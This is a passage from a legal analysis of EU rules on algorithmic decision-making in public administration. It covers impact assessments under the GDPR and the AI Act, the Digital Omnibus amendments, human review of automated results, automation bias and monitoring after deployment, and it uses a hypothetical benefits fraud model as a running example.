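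The weak point is that the agency itself judges whether the remaining risk is high. If it plans to keep paying claimants during investigations, it can reasonably conclude that the risk is not high, and the authority may never see the assessment. If the agency later starts suspending payments, it must review that conclusion, but the authority will probably find out about the change only through a complaint or an inspection.

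Other rules apply if the agency has criminal investigation powers and uses the scores to investigate fraud as a crime. The Law Enforcement Directive requires a general description of the processing, the risks and the planned measures. It does not mention a necessity test or claimants' views for this assessment, although the Charter still requires the processing to be necessary and proportionate. EU institutions consult the EDPS.

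| Who processes the data | Provisions | When consultation is required | Time for written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency making administrative checks | GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | High risk remains despite the planned measures | 8 weeks, plus 6 |
| Police or another authority investigating crime | Law Enforcement Directive, Articles 27 and 28 | For a new filing system, if the assessment indicates a high risk or the type of processing involves one | 6 weeks, plus 1 month |
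| EU institution doing ordinary administrative work | Regulation 2018/1725, Articles 39 and 40 | Much as under the GDPR | 8 weeks, plus 6 |
| EU agency handling operational data on crime | Regulation 2018/1725, Articles 89 and 90 | Much as under the Directive | 6 weeks, plus 1 month |

The Law Enforcement Directive requires a less detailed assessment than the GDPR, but it requires consultation in more situations. A police force that creates a new filing system with risky new technology may have to consult the supervisory authority even if it believes its safeguards are sufficient.

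### Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act with the changes marked. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. Lawyers call Annex III systems "stand-alone" because they are not part of a regulated product.

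Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview uses an application for a public benefit as an example of the problem of opaque AI results.

The Act probably covers the fraud scores, at least if the agency uses them to help decide whether to stop or reclaim payments. The company might argue that its software does not evaluate eligibility and only shows investigators where to look, much as the UK Home Office defended its visa tool. But Recital 58 of the Act mentions decisions on whether beneficiaries are "legitimately entitled" to a benefit, and Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud belongs to the separate entry on credit scoring.

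A system in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. It must also perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improve work a person has already completed, or look for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them. Software that sorts scanned claim forms by type would probably qualify. Systems that profile people never qualify, so the fraud model is not exempt.

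Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published drafts on 19 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

If the agency instead used a fixed checklist written by its own staff, the AI Act would not apply. The checklist could still flag thousands of honest claimants, so the data protection impact assessment would be just as necessary.

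### What must the provider prepare?

Under Article 9, the company must manage risks for as long as the system exists. It has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

Before selling the system, the company must test it against measures and thresholds it set in advance. If it requires at least one flag in four to be correct, the fraud model fails, because only 2,000 of its 10,000 flags are correct. A company that could set the threshold after seeing the results might choose one in five and report a pass.

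Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reduce through design, development or information for users. The company can advise the agency against suspending payments to everyone the software flags, but cannot prevent it.

The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Past claims are a difficult source because, like police records, they show wrongdoing only where someone looked for it. If investigators focused on single parents, the model may learn to treat single parents as suspicious.

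An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose 196,000 of the 200,000 claims are honest, and 36,000 of those come from single parents. If 3,600 of the 8,000 wrong flags concern single parents, the software wrongly flags 10% of honest single parents but less than 3% of other honest claimants. Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for such biases and take measures against them.

Ethnic bias is harder to find, since testing for it may require data that the law specially protects. The original Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases, if other data would not work and access was strictly limited. The new Article 4a, added by the Omnibus, keeps this permission and extends it to deployers. The agency could therefore test the model on its own claimants, but Article 4a does not require it to.

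The company must record all this in technical documentation before it sells the system. The documentation also covers the design of human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

### Who checks that the system conforms?

The company then carries out a conformity assessment. For a benefits system, it uses internal control, so no outsider has to examine the system at this stage. The company checks its quality management, examines its documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that it designed the system as documented. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

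| Type of system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Benefits, recruitment, exams, credit scoring, most police and migration uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or an outside assessor, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems without such standards | An outside assessor, known as a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product legislation specifies, often a notified body |

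When a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Recital 43 of the Omnibus confirms that, within Annex III, outside assessment "currently concerns only biometric AI systems".

Critics object that most providers therefore certify themselves. A company that has spent two years building a fraud model has an interest in finding the remaining risk acceptable. Claimants bear that risk, although they did not choose the product and cannot switch to another.

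The legislature explains in recital 125 that outside assessment should be limited, at least initially, because certifiers have experience with product safety but little with risks of this kind. A false declaration can also lead to a fine after an inspection. An outside certificate is no guarantee either. A notified body had approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer whose breast implants contained industrial silicone.

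These replies are a better justification for a cautious start than for a permanent arrangement. Certifiers will not gain experience with benefits systems if no one asks them to assess any. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses by delegated act. Until then, an agency can make an independent audit a condition of the contract.

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

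The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into technical detail. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write the standards for AI at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but following a standard is usually safer.

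This gives the standards organisations considerable influence over questions that are not purely technical. An engineer can calculate that the fraud model wrongly flags 10% of one group and less than 3% of another, but whether an agency may accept that gap depends on anti-discrimination law and, within the limits that law sets, on political choice.

Harmonised standards have been hard for the public to access because standards organisations sell them and claim copyright. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four of these standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. In Case C-588/21 P, decided on 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public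 interest in disclosing them.

A claimants' organisation should therefore be able to obtain a finished AI standard from the Commission on request. The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards or open up the committees that write them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), of 27 November, addresses the drafting stage. The Ombudsman's requests are not binding, but transparency during drafting arguably helps claimants more than access afterwards, when a standard is hard to change.

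### What must providers and public bodies register?

Before selling the fraud model, the company must enter it in an EU database. The agency must then register its own use. If the agency finds that the company has not registered the model, the agency must not use it and must inform the company. Most of the database is public, but entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure appear in national registers.

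The agency's database entry must summarise its fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection impact assessment. These summaries may be the most useful part of the database for claimants, because neither law requires the agency to publish the full assessments.

Companies that rely on the exemption for minor tasks must register too. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but AI Law Wiki reports that the political agreement of May 2026 restored it. Recital 22 of the final text calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. In its entry, the company must still state which exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it has made the system available.

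That saves very little work, since the company must still document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The public loses more, because a journalist who finds a fraud tool registered as a "preparatory task" will see the exemption the company claims but not its reasons.

### What must the agency assess under the AI Act?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private entities providing public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among these services, so an agency could not avoid the duty by paying a private firm to run a benefit scheme. Banks and insurers have the same duty when they use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

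The agency must cover six points:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints

The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has to develop. Article 27 does not require the agency to wait for an answer. The agency must update the information if one of the points changes, and in similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It should be cautious about relying on the provider's work, since the provider may know nothing about how this agency treats a flagged claimant.

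The six points overlap with the data protection impact assessment, which must also describe the processing, the risks and the safeguards. Both assessments should look beyond privacy, because the GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. In practice, an assessment led by data protection staff may cover security and storage periods in detail but barely address whether disabled claimants can explain themselves to an investigator. The AI Act's assessment makes such questions harder to overlook, because it starts from the affected groups.

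None of the six points covers whether the agency should use the system at all. The necessity and proportionality part of the data protection assessment does, so an agency needs both assessments to evaluate the system fully.

The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the original rule on overlap, which is that the new assessment "shall complement" the data protection one. The Omnibus now lets the agency refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in, so it doesn't have to write the same description twice. The agency must still address any point that the older document fails to cover, although a hurried official could easily assume otherwise.

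### Which duties apply now?

The EU adopted the Omnibus only weeks before the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

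The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, points out that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems but not Section 5, so the rules on conformity assessment and registration in Section 5 formally apply already. They have almost nothing to apply to, however, because the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk, what they must comply with and who must have them assessed. The sensible reading is that neither the company nor the agency has to complete these steps for the fraud model yet.

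If the company puts its model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply until the model's design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030. Recital 39 extends it to later copies of the same unchanged model, so the agency could buy a copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, but some systems for public authorities have until 2030.

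A fraud model that an agency starts using in December 2026 could run for more than three and a half years without a conformity assessment or a fundamental rights impact assessment under the Act. This gap is serious because benefits systems affect the people who would be hurt most by a mistake. Companies also have a reason to launch before the deadline.

In the meantime, the agency must still carry out the data protection impact assessment, consult the authority if necessary, and take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. The AI Act's prohibitions, most of which have applied since February 2025, may also rule out some fraud models. The Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from unrelated facts, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. Under the guidelines, this is prohibited social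 scoring if it leads to unjustified treatment, but agencies may use relevant and lawfully collected data. The agency should therefore check its list of data against the prohibitions now, ideally as part of the data protection assessment.

### Is the burden excessive?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. AI Law Wiki reports that the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE also saw a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, while the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the changes for weakening key protections.

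In recital 2, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union wrote that compliance had been heavier than expected, largely because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. If so, more time is a sensible remedy, because a company that must guess what "sufficiently representative" means will spend more than one that can follow a standard.

Raposo is right that the core requirements have barely changed, so anyone who found them excessive in 2026 will probably still find them excessive in December 2027. For the fraud model, though, it is hard to identify a requirement that should be dropped. The agency must examine the risks to claimants under the GDPR anyway, and a company that does not know how often its model is wrong about single parents is not ready to sell it. The argument that the requirements are excessive is more convincing for a small company whose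 product has only a minor effect on people. The exemptions and simplified documentation help such companies, but they must still work out whether they qualify.

### Can an assessment be more than paperwork?

The opposite criticism is that an organisation can complete every form without changing anything. The agency normally writes its assessment after deciding that it wants the system. It can describe a risk, promise training for investigators and continue as planned. The market surveillance authority may receive hundreds of these documents and has no duty to approve any of them.

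Amsterdam's experience shows that early testing can nevertheless stop a project. The city developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Its first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers corrected it, and their analysis suggested that the correction worked. In a live trial in 2023, however, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city was willing to accept this negative result and abandoned the model. Although EU law can require a test, it cannot easily make an authority willing to accept the outcome.

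The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for European legislation, proposed stricter rules in 2022. Its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used by Public Administration* are not binding, but a legislature could adopt them. They apply to algorithmic systems in general, so a benefits agency could not avoid them by replacing its model with a simple scorecard. Some systems always need an assessment, some never do, and for the rest the authority answers a screening questionnaire to determine their risk level.

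The authority's report must assess whether the system is lawful and proportionate, how well it works, and how it may affect fundamental rights, society and the administration itself. For high-risk systems, an independent expert board examines the report, and the public can take part before the authority completes it. The single parents in the example could then object before the agency scored their claims, and experts with no stake in the purchase would have checked the company's figures.

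Such a procedure takes time and money, and a small municipality might struggle to find qualified experts. Published assessments also have to leave out details that would help people commit fraud. These are good reasons to reserve the full procedure for systems with serious consequences, as the Model Rules do. Member States could adopt similar rules for their own administrations while the AI Act's duties are postponed, starting with systems that can stop a person's income.

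## What must a human check before a result becomes a decision?

A system can pass every assessment before deployment and still be wrong about a particular person. EU law therefore often puts a human between the software's result and the decision. How much this protects people depends on whether the human must review every result or only contested ones, and on whether she has the time, information and authority to disagree with the result.

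### How must officials review a passenger hit?

Passenger screening has the strictest rule. According to the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, an official must individually review every positive match by non-automated means. The authority that receives a confirmed match may not rely on the automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects the passenger. Both the official who reviews the match and the police officer who then receives it must therefore use their judgment.

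The PNR Directive does not describe how officials should review hits, so one official could discard a hit that a colleague would confirm. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU required Member States to lay down clear and precise rules that guide the officials and keep the unit's practice uniform. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, these rules must include "objective review criteria" for verifying a hit. The official must be able to check whether the hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was non-discriminatory.

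Suppose the software matches the passenger from Montreal with a wanted woman of the same name. The review criteria could require the official to compare dates of birth and passport numbers, confirm that the alert is still active, and check that the offence is serious enough and linked to air travel. A hit based on her route and method of payment is harder to review, because there is no second record to compare with hers. The official needs to know which criterion she met, why investigators associate it with smuggling, and which facts in the booking count against suspicion.

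The second task, checking for discrimination, is difficult to do from a single hit. An official may notice that a criterion refers to religion, but cannot tell from one booking that a neutral rule about late cash payments mostly flags members of a minority. To let reviewers detect this, the unit has to give them figures covering many hits.

The unit must also keep records of the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful. An entry reading "checked and confirmed" would be of little use to a data protection officer, who could verify more from a record of what the official compared and why she found the suspicion reasonable.

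The unit may not pass on a hit that the review does not substantiate. When it does pass on a hit, the police must take the reviewer's findings into account and, where appropriate, prefer them to the software's result. A police officer therefore can't ignore the reviewer's doubts about identity just because the software found a match.

### When does the GDPR prohibit automated decisions?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the general rule for companies and most public bodies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling. Stopping a benefit has legal effects, and the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

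Although Article 22 is worded as a "right", it is a prohibition in principle and applies without anyone having to invoke it. The CJEU held this in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

An organisation may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency can realistically rely only on legal authorisation, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money to live are hardly free to refuse consent. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

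An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 allows human intervention to come after the decision and only at the person's request. A bank may refuse a loan automatically and have an employee review the application only if the customer later complains. In passenger screening, an official reviews the hit before anyone acts on it, whether or not the passenger asks.

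### Can a score already be a decision?

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies this score to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA about her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

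In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. One reason was that, according to the referring German court, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) regards this finding as the reason the score counted as a decision.

The other reason was a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask the bank to explain the logic behind it. But the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to tell her. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that treating the score as only preparatory would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22".

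The judgment did not make credit scoring unlawful. The CJEU left the German court to examine whether national law validly authorised the practice. A score is not always a decision, since a bank may treat it as one factor among several and often depart from it. The Court did not specify how often a bank must depart from the score for it not to count as a decision.

### When does an official stop being the decision-maker?

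The benefits agency in the earlier example uses software that flags 10,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The agency suspends payments only when an official signs the decision, so it tells claimants that a human decides.

Suppose the official sees the score, has two minutes per case, and suspends payment in 9,500 of the 10,000 cases. Even if those 9,500 include every fraudulent claim, she has suspended payment to at least 7,500 honest people. She probably did not reach that result by examining the evidence. The score determines the outcome almost every time, as it did in OQ's case, so the agency should treat the decision as automated.

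Now suppose she has half an hour for each case, reads the file, asks the claimant about inconsistencies and suspends payment in 2,300 cases. The software still influences her by choosing which files she reads, but she decides whether to suspend payment.

The rate of agreement alone is not enough to distinguish the two situations. If the software were right about 95% of the claims it flagged, a careful official would also suspend payment in about 9,500 cases. Distinguishing them therefore requires looking at how she works, and in particular whether she would notice and act on a document that contradicted the score. Guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018 similarly require meaningful review by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

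An official who signs a decision is not the decision-maker if the score normally determines the outcome and she has no real opportunity to reach a different one.

SCHUFA supports that conclusion, though not completely, because the case involved a scoring company, a bank and a customer, while the agency in the example both runs the software and makes the decision. The gap in protection is smaller in the example, because a claimant can ask the agency about both the score and the suspension. But the Court's factual reason applies equally within a single organisation. If a private company ran the model and sent the agency only the scores, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA, and the company might have to comply with Article 22.

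Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because its prohibition and the attached safeguards no longer apply once a human really makes the decision. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so that the organisation applies effective oversight as if the software were acting alone. The EDPS offered this as practical advice and expressly gave no legal interpretation, but the presumption fits the reasoning in SCHUFA well.

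### What is different for the police?

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires Member States to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. Consent and contracts are not exceptions, which makes sense because a suspect has little power to bargain with the police. The authorising law must provide at least a right to human intervention. The rights to express a view and to challenge the decision appear only in a recital, which is not binding on its own.

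| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | PNR Directive, Articles 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When software may decide alone | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Authorising law | Never, if the decision adversely or significantly affects the passenger |
| Human involvement | On request for contract and consent; otherwise as the authorising law provides | At least a right to obtain it | Review of every hit before the unit passes it on |

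Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion. The ban applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a police force cannot use the officer's approval as a defence.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU interpreted only the GDPR, but its reasoning probably applies to both provisions because they use much the same words. Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool in 2017 that classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. A police force in the EU that did the same could not safely assume that Article 11 did not apply just because an officer had formally made the decision.

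### What does human oversight mean in the AI Act?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider may build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

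The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, detect malfunctions and interpret the results correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse a result, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

The company could design the fraud software to show the official the main reasons for a score and let her reject the score with a button. If the agency's managers reprimand her whenever she uses the button, the agency has not given her the authority that Article 26 requires, even though the company has designed the system properly.

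Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to review each result. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so for some systems it may be enough for a supervisor to watch overall performance and be able to intervene. The GDPR applies separately, so a bank could comply with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR by refusing loans automatically when no exception applies.

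Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. When a system compares a face in a crowd with a database and reports a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed the identification. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only about four. In practice the number will be higher, because two people will often be misled by the same resemblance. It will be higher still if the second reviewer knows what the first decided.

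According to the EDPS, one person can review the other's decision in such a check, or both can judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so that a first judgment does not influence the second. The word "separately" in the AI Act points towards the second method, or at least rules out a supervisor who countersigns without looking at the images.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Act does not limit this exception to emergencies, even though a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Some flexibility is reasonable, for example when a single officer is on duty and the suspect is about to leave, but a legislature that uses the exception should explain why a second officer could not look at the images remotely.

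These and the AI Act's other duties for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Officials discarded more than four in five passenger screening hits in 2018 and 2019. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that so many false identifications should themselves have shown that the analysis is unsuitable. The discards are somewhat encouraging because they show that reviewers were not simply accepting what the software produced, but the figures don't show whether they discarded the right hits.

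The EDPS cites a worse result from an external audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the benefits agency, this figure does not prove that the officers were careless, because the recommendations may usually have been right.

Experiments can show how often people accept wrong recommendations, because the researchers know which ones are wrong. In one published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

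Explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance, and a simple one can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS also describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Some received recommendations from a machine-learning system, with different kinds of explanation. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. Other research found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right, so their effect seems to depend heavily on the situation.

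The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reported the most relevant experiments on discrimination in 2025. It studied 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending in the field, and also held interviews and workshops. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. One of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, participants did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations to the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests openly.

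Reviewers may not find out when they are wrong, which is a serious problem for any law that relies on them to remove discrimination. A radiologist may eventually learn that she misread an image, but a recruiter who rejects a qualified woman seldom finds out how well that woman would have done the job. A reviewer can also share the software's bias and so see nothing to correct.

The medical experiments are limited as evidence about public administration. Doctors reading test images work under different conditions from officials with a backlog of claims, and researchers often include more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce. The experiments show that reviewers are least reliable when the software is wrong, which is when legally required review matters most, but they do not show that human review makes decisions worse overall.

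### What makes a review work?

The EDPS, drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real power to override the system, and intentions that fit their role. The last condition covers a common failure, in which the reviewer could correct the system but has reasons not to.

Human reviewers may lack the power to change a result in practice, as some did in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to place job seekers in three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. When managers forbid staff to change a result, it is not plausibly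 a human decision.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, incentives discouraged employees from checking debt notices carefully. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had declared and generated the notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking them, but they were rewarded for meeting targets for the number issued, and many processed notices without a proper review. Better training would probably have changed little, because an employee who checked carefully would have missed her target.

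The contrast with passenger screening suggests that it also matters whether reviewers have information the software lacked. An official who compares passport numbers can tell that two women with the same name are different people. But an adviser who sees only a job seeker's category and the data used to calculate it has little basis for disagreeing with the category, however much time she has.

Training staff with examples of system failure can reduce automation bias. An organisation can also ask reviewers for their own assessment before showing them the software's, as some radiology departments do. The benefits agency could do this by giving officials a mix of flagged and unflagged claims without the scores.

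A Passenger Information Unit cannot easily copy that method. Its officials know that every record they receive is a hit, and mixing in ordinary bookings would make them read the details of passengers with no known link to crime. Threat Image Projection, a technique used at airports, avoids this problem by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and telling screeners whether they spotted them. A unit could similarly insert invented bookings that look suspicious at first but contain a clear reason to discard the hit. If officials confirmed most of these hits, the unit would know that its review was failing before a real passenger was harmed.

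Human review cannot correct the faults of every system. The EDPS warns that organisations may test less thoroughly because they expect staff to catch errors, and may then blame the employee who missed one. It recommends rejecting systems that are scientifically unreliable or conflict with fundamental rights, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. A recruiter who watches the same video cannot reliably tell whether the software has identified an applicant's feelings correctly.

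### How might Article 22 change?

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package on data, privacy and cybersecurity. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. It would also extend the contract exception to decisions that a human could have made.

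The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the new wording turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A rule that allows something only in three situations still forbids it in all others, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. But the wording could still influence courts, which normally interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

EDRi's objection to the contract exception is stronger. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Commission's wording requires only that the decision be necessary for the contract, not that automating it be necessary. Almost every contract requires a decision about whether to enter into it, so this condition would exclude very little. A landlord with 20 applicants could let software reject 19 of them, even if a person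 could read the applications in an afternoon. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also opposes making automated decisions easier.

The case for the change is that the present text is unclear. A lender with 50,000 applications could in theory always hire more staff, so on a strict reading automation would never be necessary and the contract exception would be almost useless. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council of the EU says the clarification is needed to make Article 22 easier to apply to contracts. The concern is fair for large numbers of applications, but under the guidelines endorsed by the EDPB, a very high volume can already make automation necessary. The Commission's wording goes well beyond high-volume cases.

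The EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, a company that scored files without names might have argued that it could not identify anyone, so the GDPR, including Article 22 on automated decisions, did not apply to it.

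The Council has changed its position on Article 22 during the negotiations. Its first draft deleted the Commission's amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April it brought back a milder version that kept the prohibition and put the clarification about contracts in a recital. The draft of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions. Its recital added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. The recital compares automated methods only with one another, so the company would not have to consider whether a human could decide just as well.

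Supporters of the reform were also dissatisfied. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the legal text, expanding the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict interpretations had prompted the reform. A group of Member States led by Germany then asked for more time, and the Council postponed its agreement, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

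The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament did not yet have its own position, which it needs before negotiations between the two can begin. In June, a draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, led to a pause in the talks.

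Even if the reform passes, it will change little for the benefits agency, which has no contract with claimants and will still need a law that authorises automated decisions. The reform will also not directly change the rules for the police, because the Council's May draft leaves the corresponding changes to the Law Enforcement Directive for later legislation.

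## What must be checked once the system is running?

Officials who review individual results see one case at a time, so they may not notice that the system has become less accurate overall. The original approval does not show this either, because it was based on earlier tests of the system.

In tests, the benefits agency's fraud model flagged 10,000 of 200,000 claims. Of those, 2,000 were fraudulent, which was half of all fraudulent claims. The other 8,000 were honest, which was about 4% of all honest claims. Suppose a publicity campaign then halves the number of fraudulent claims. If the model still flags half of the fraudulent claims and the same share of honest ones, it will flag about 9,100 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The share of flags that are correct falls from 20% to 11%, even though the software is unchanged.

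Other changes can make a system worse at telling people apart. Smugglers switch routes, an alert stays in a database after the police have found the person, or a factory closes and thousands of people unlike any in the training data claim benefits for the first time. Tests before deployment use past cases, so the true error rate becomes known only once the system is in use. In Amsterdam, only a live trial showed that the corrected welfare model was still biased.

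### How did the duty to keep checking develop?

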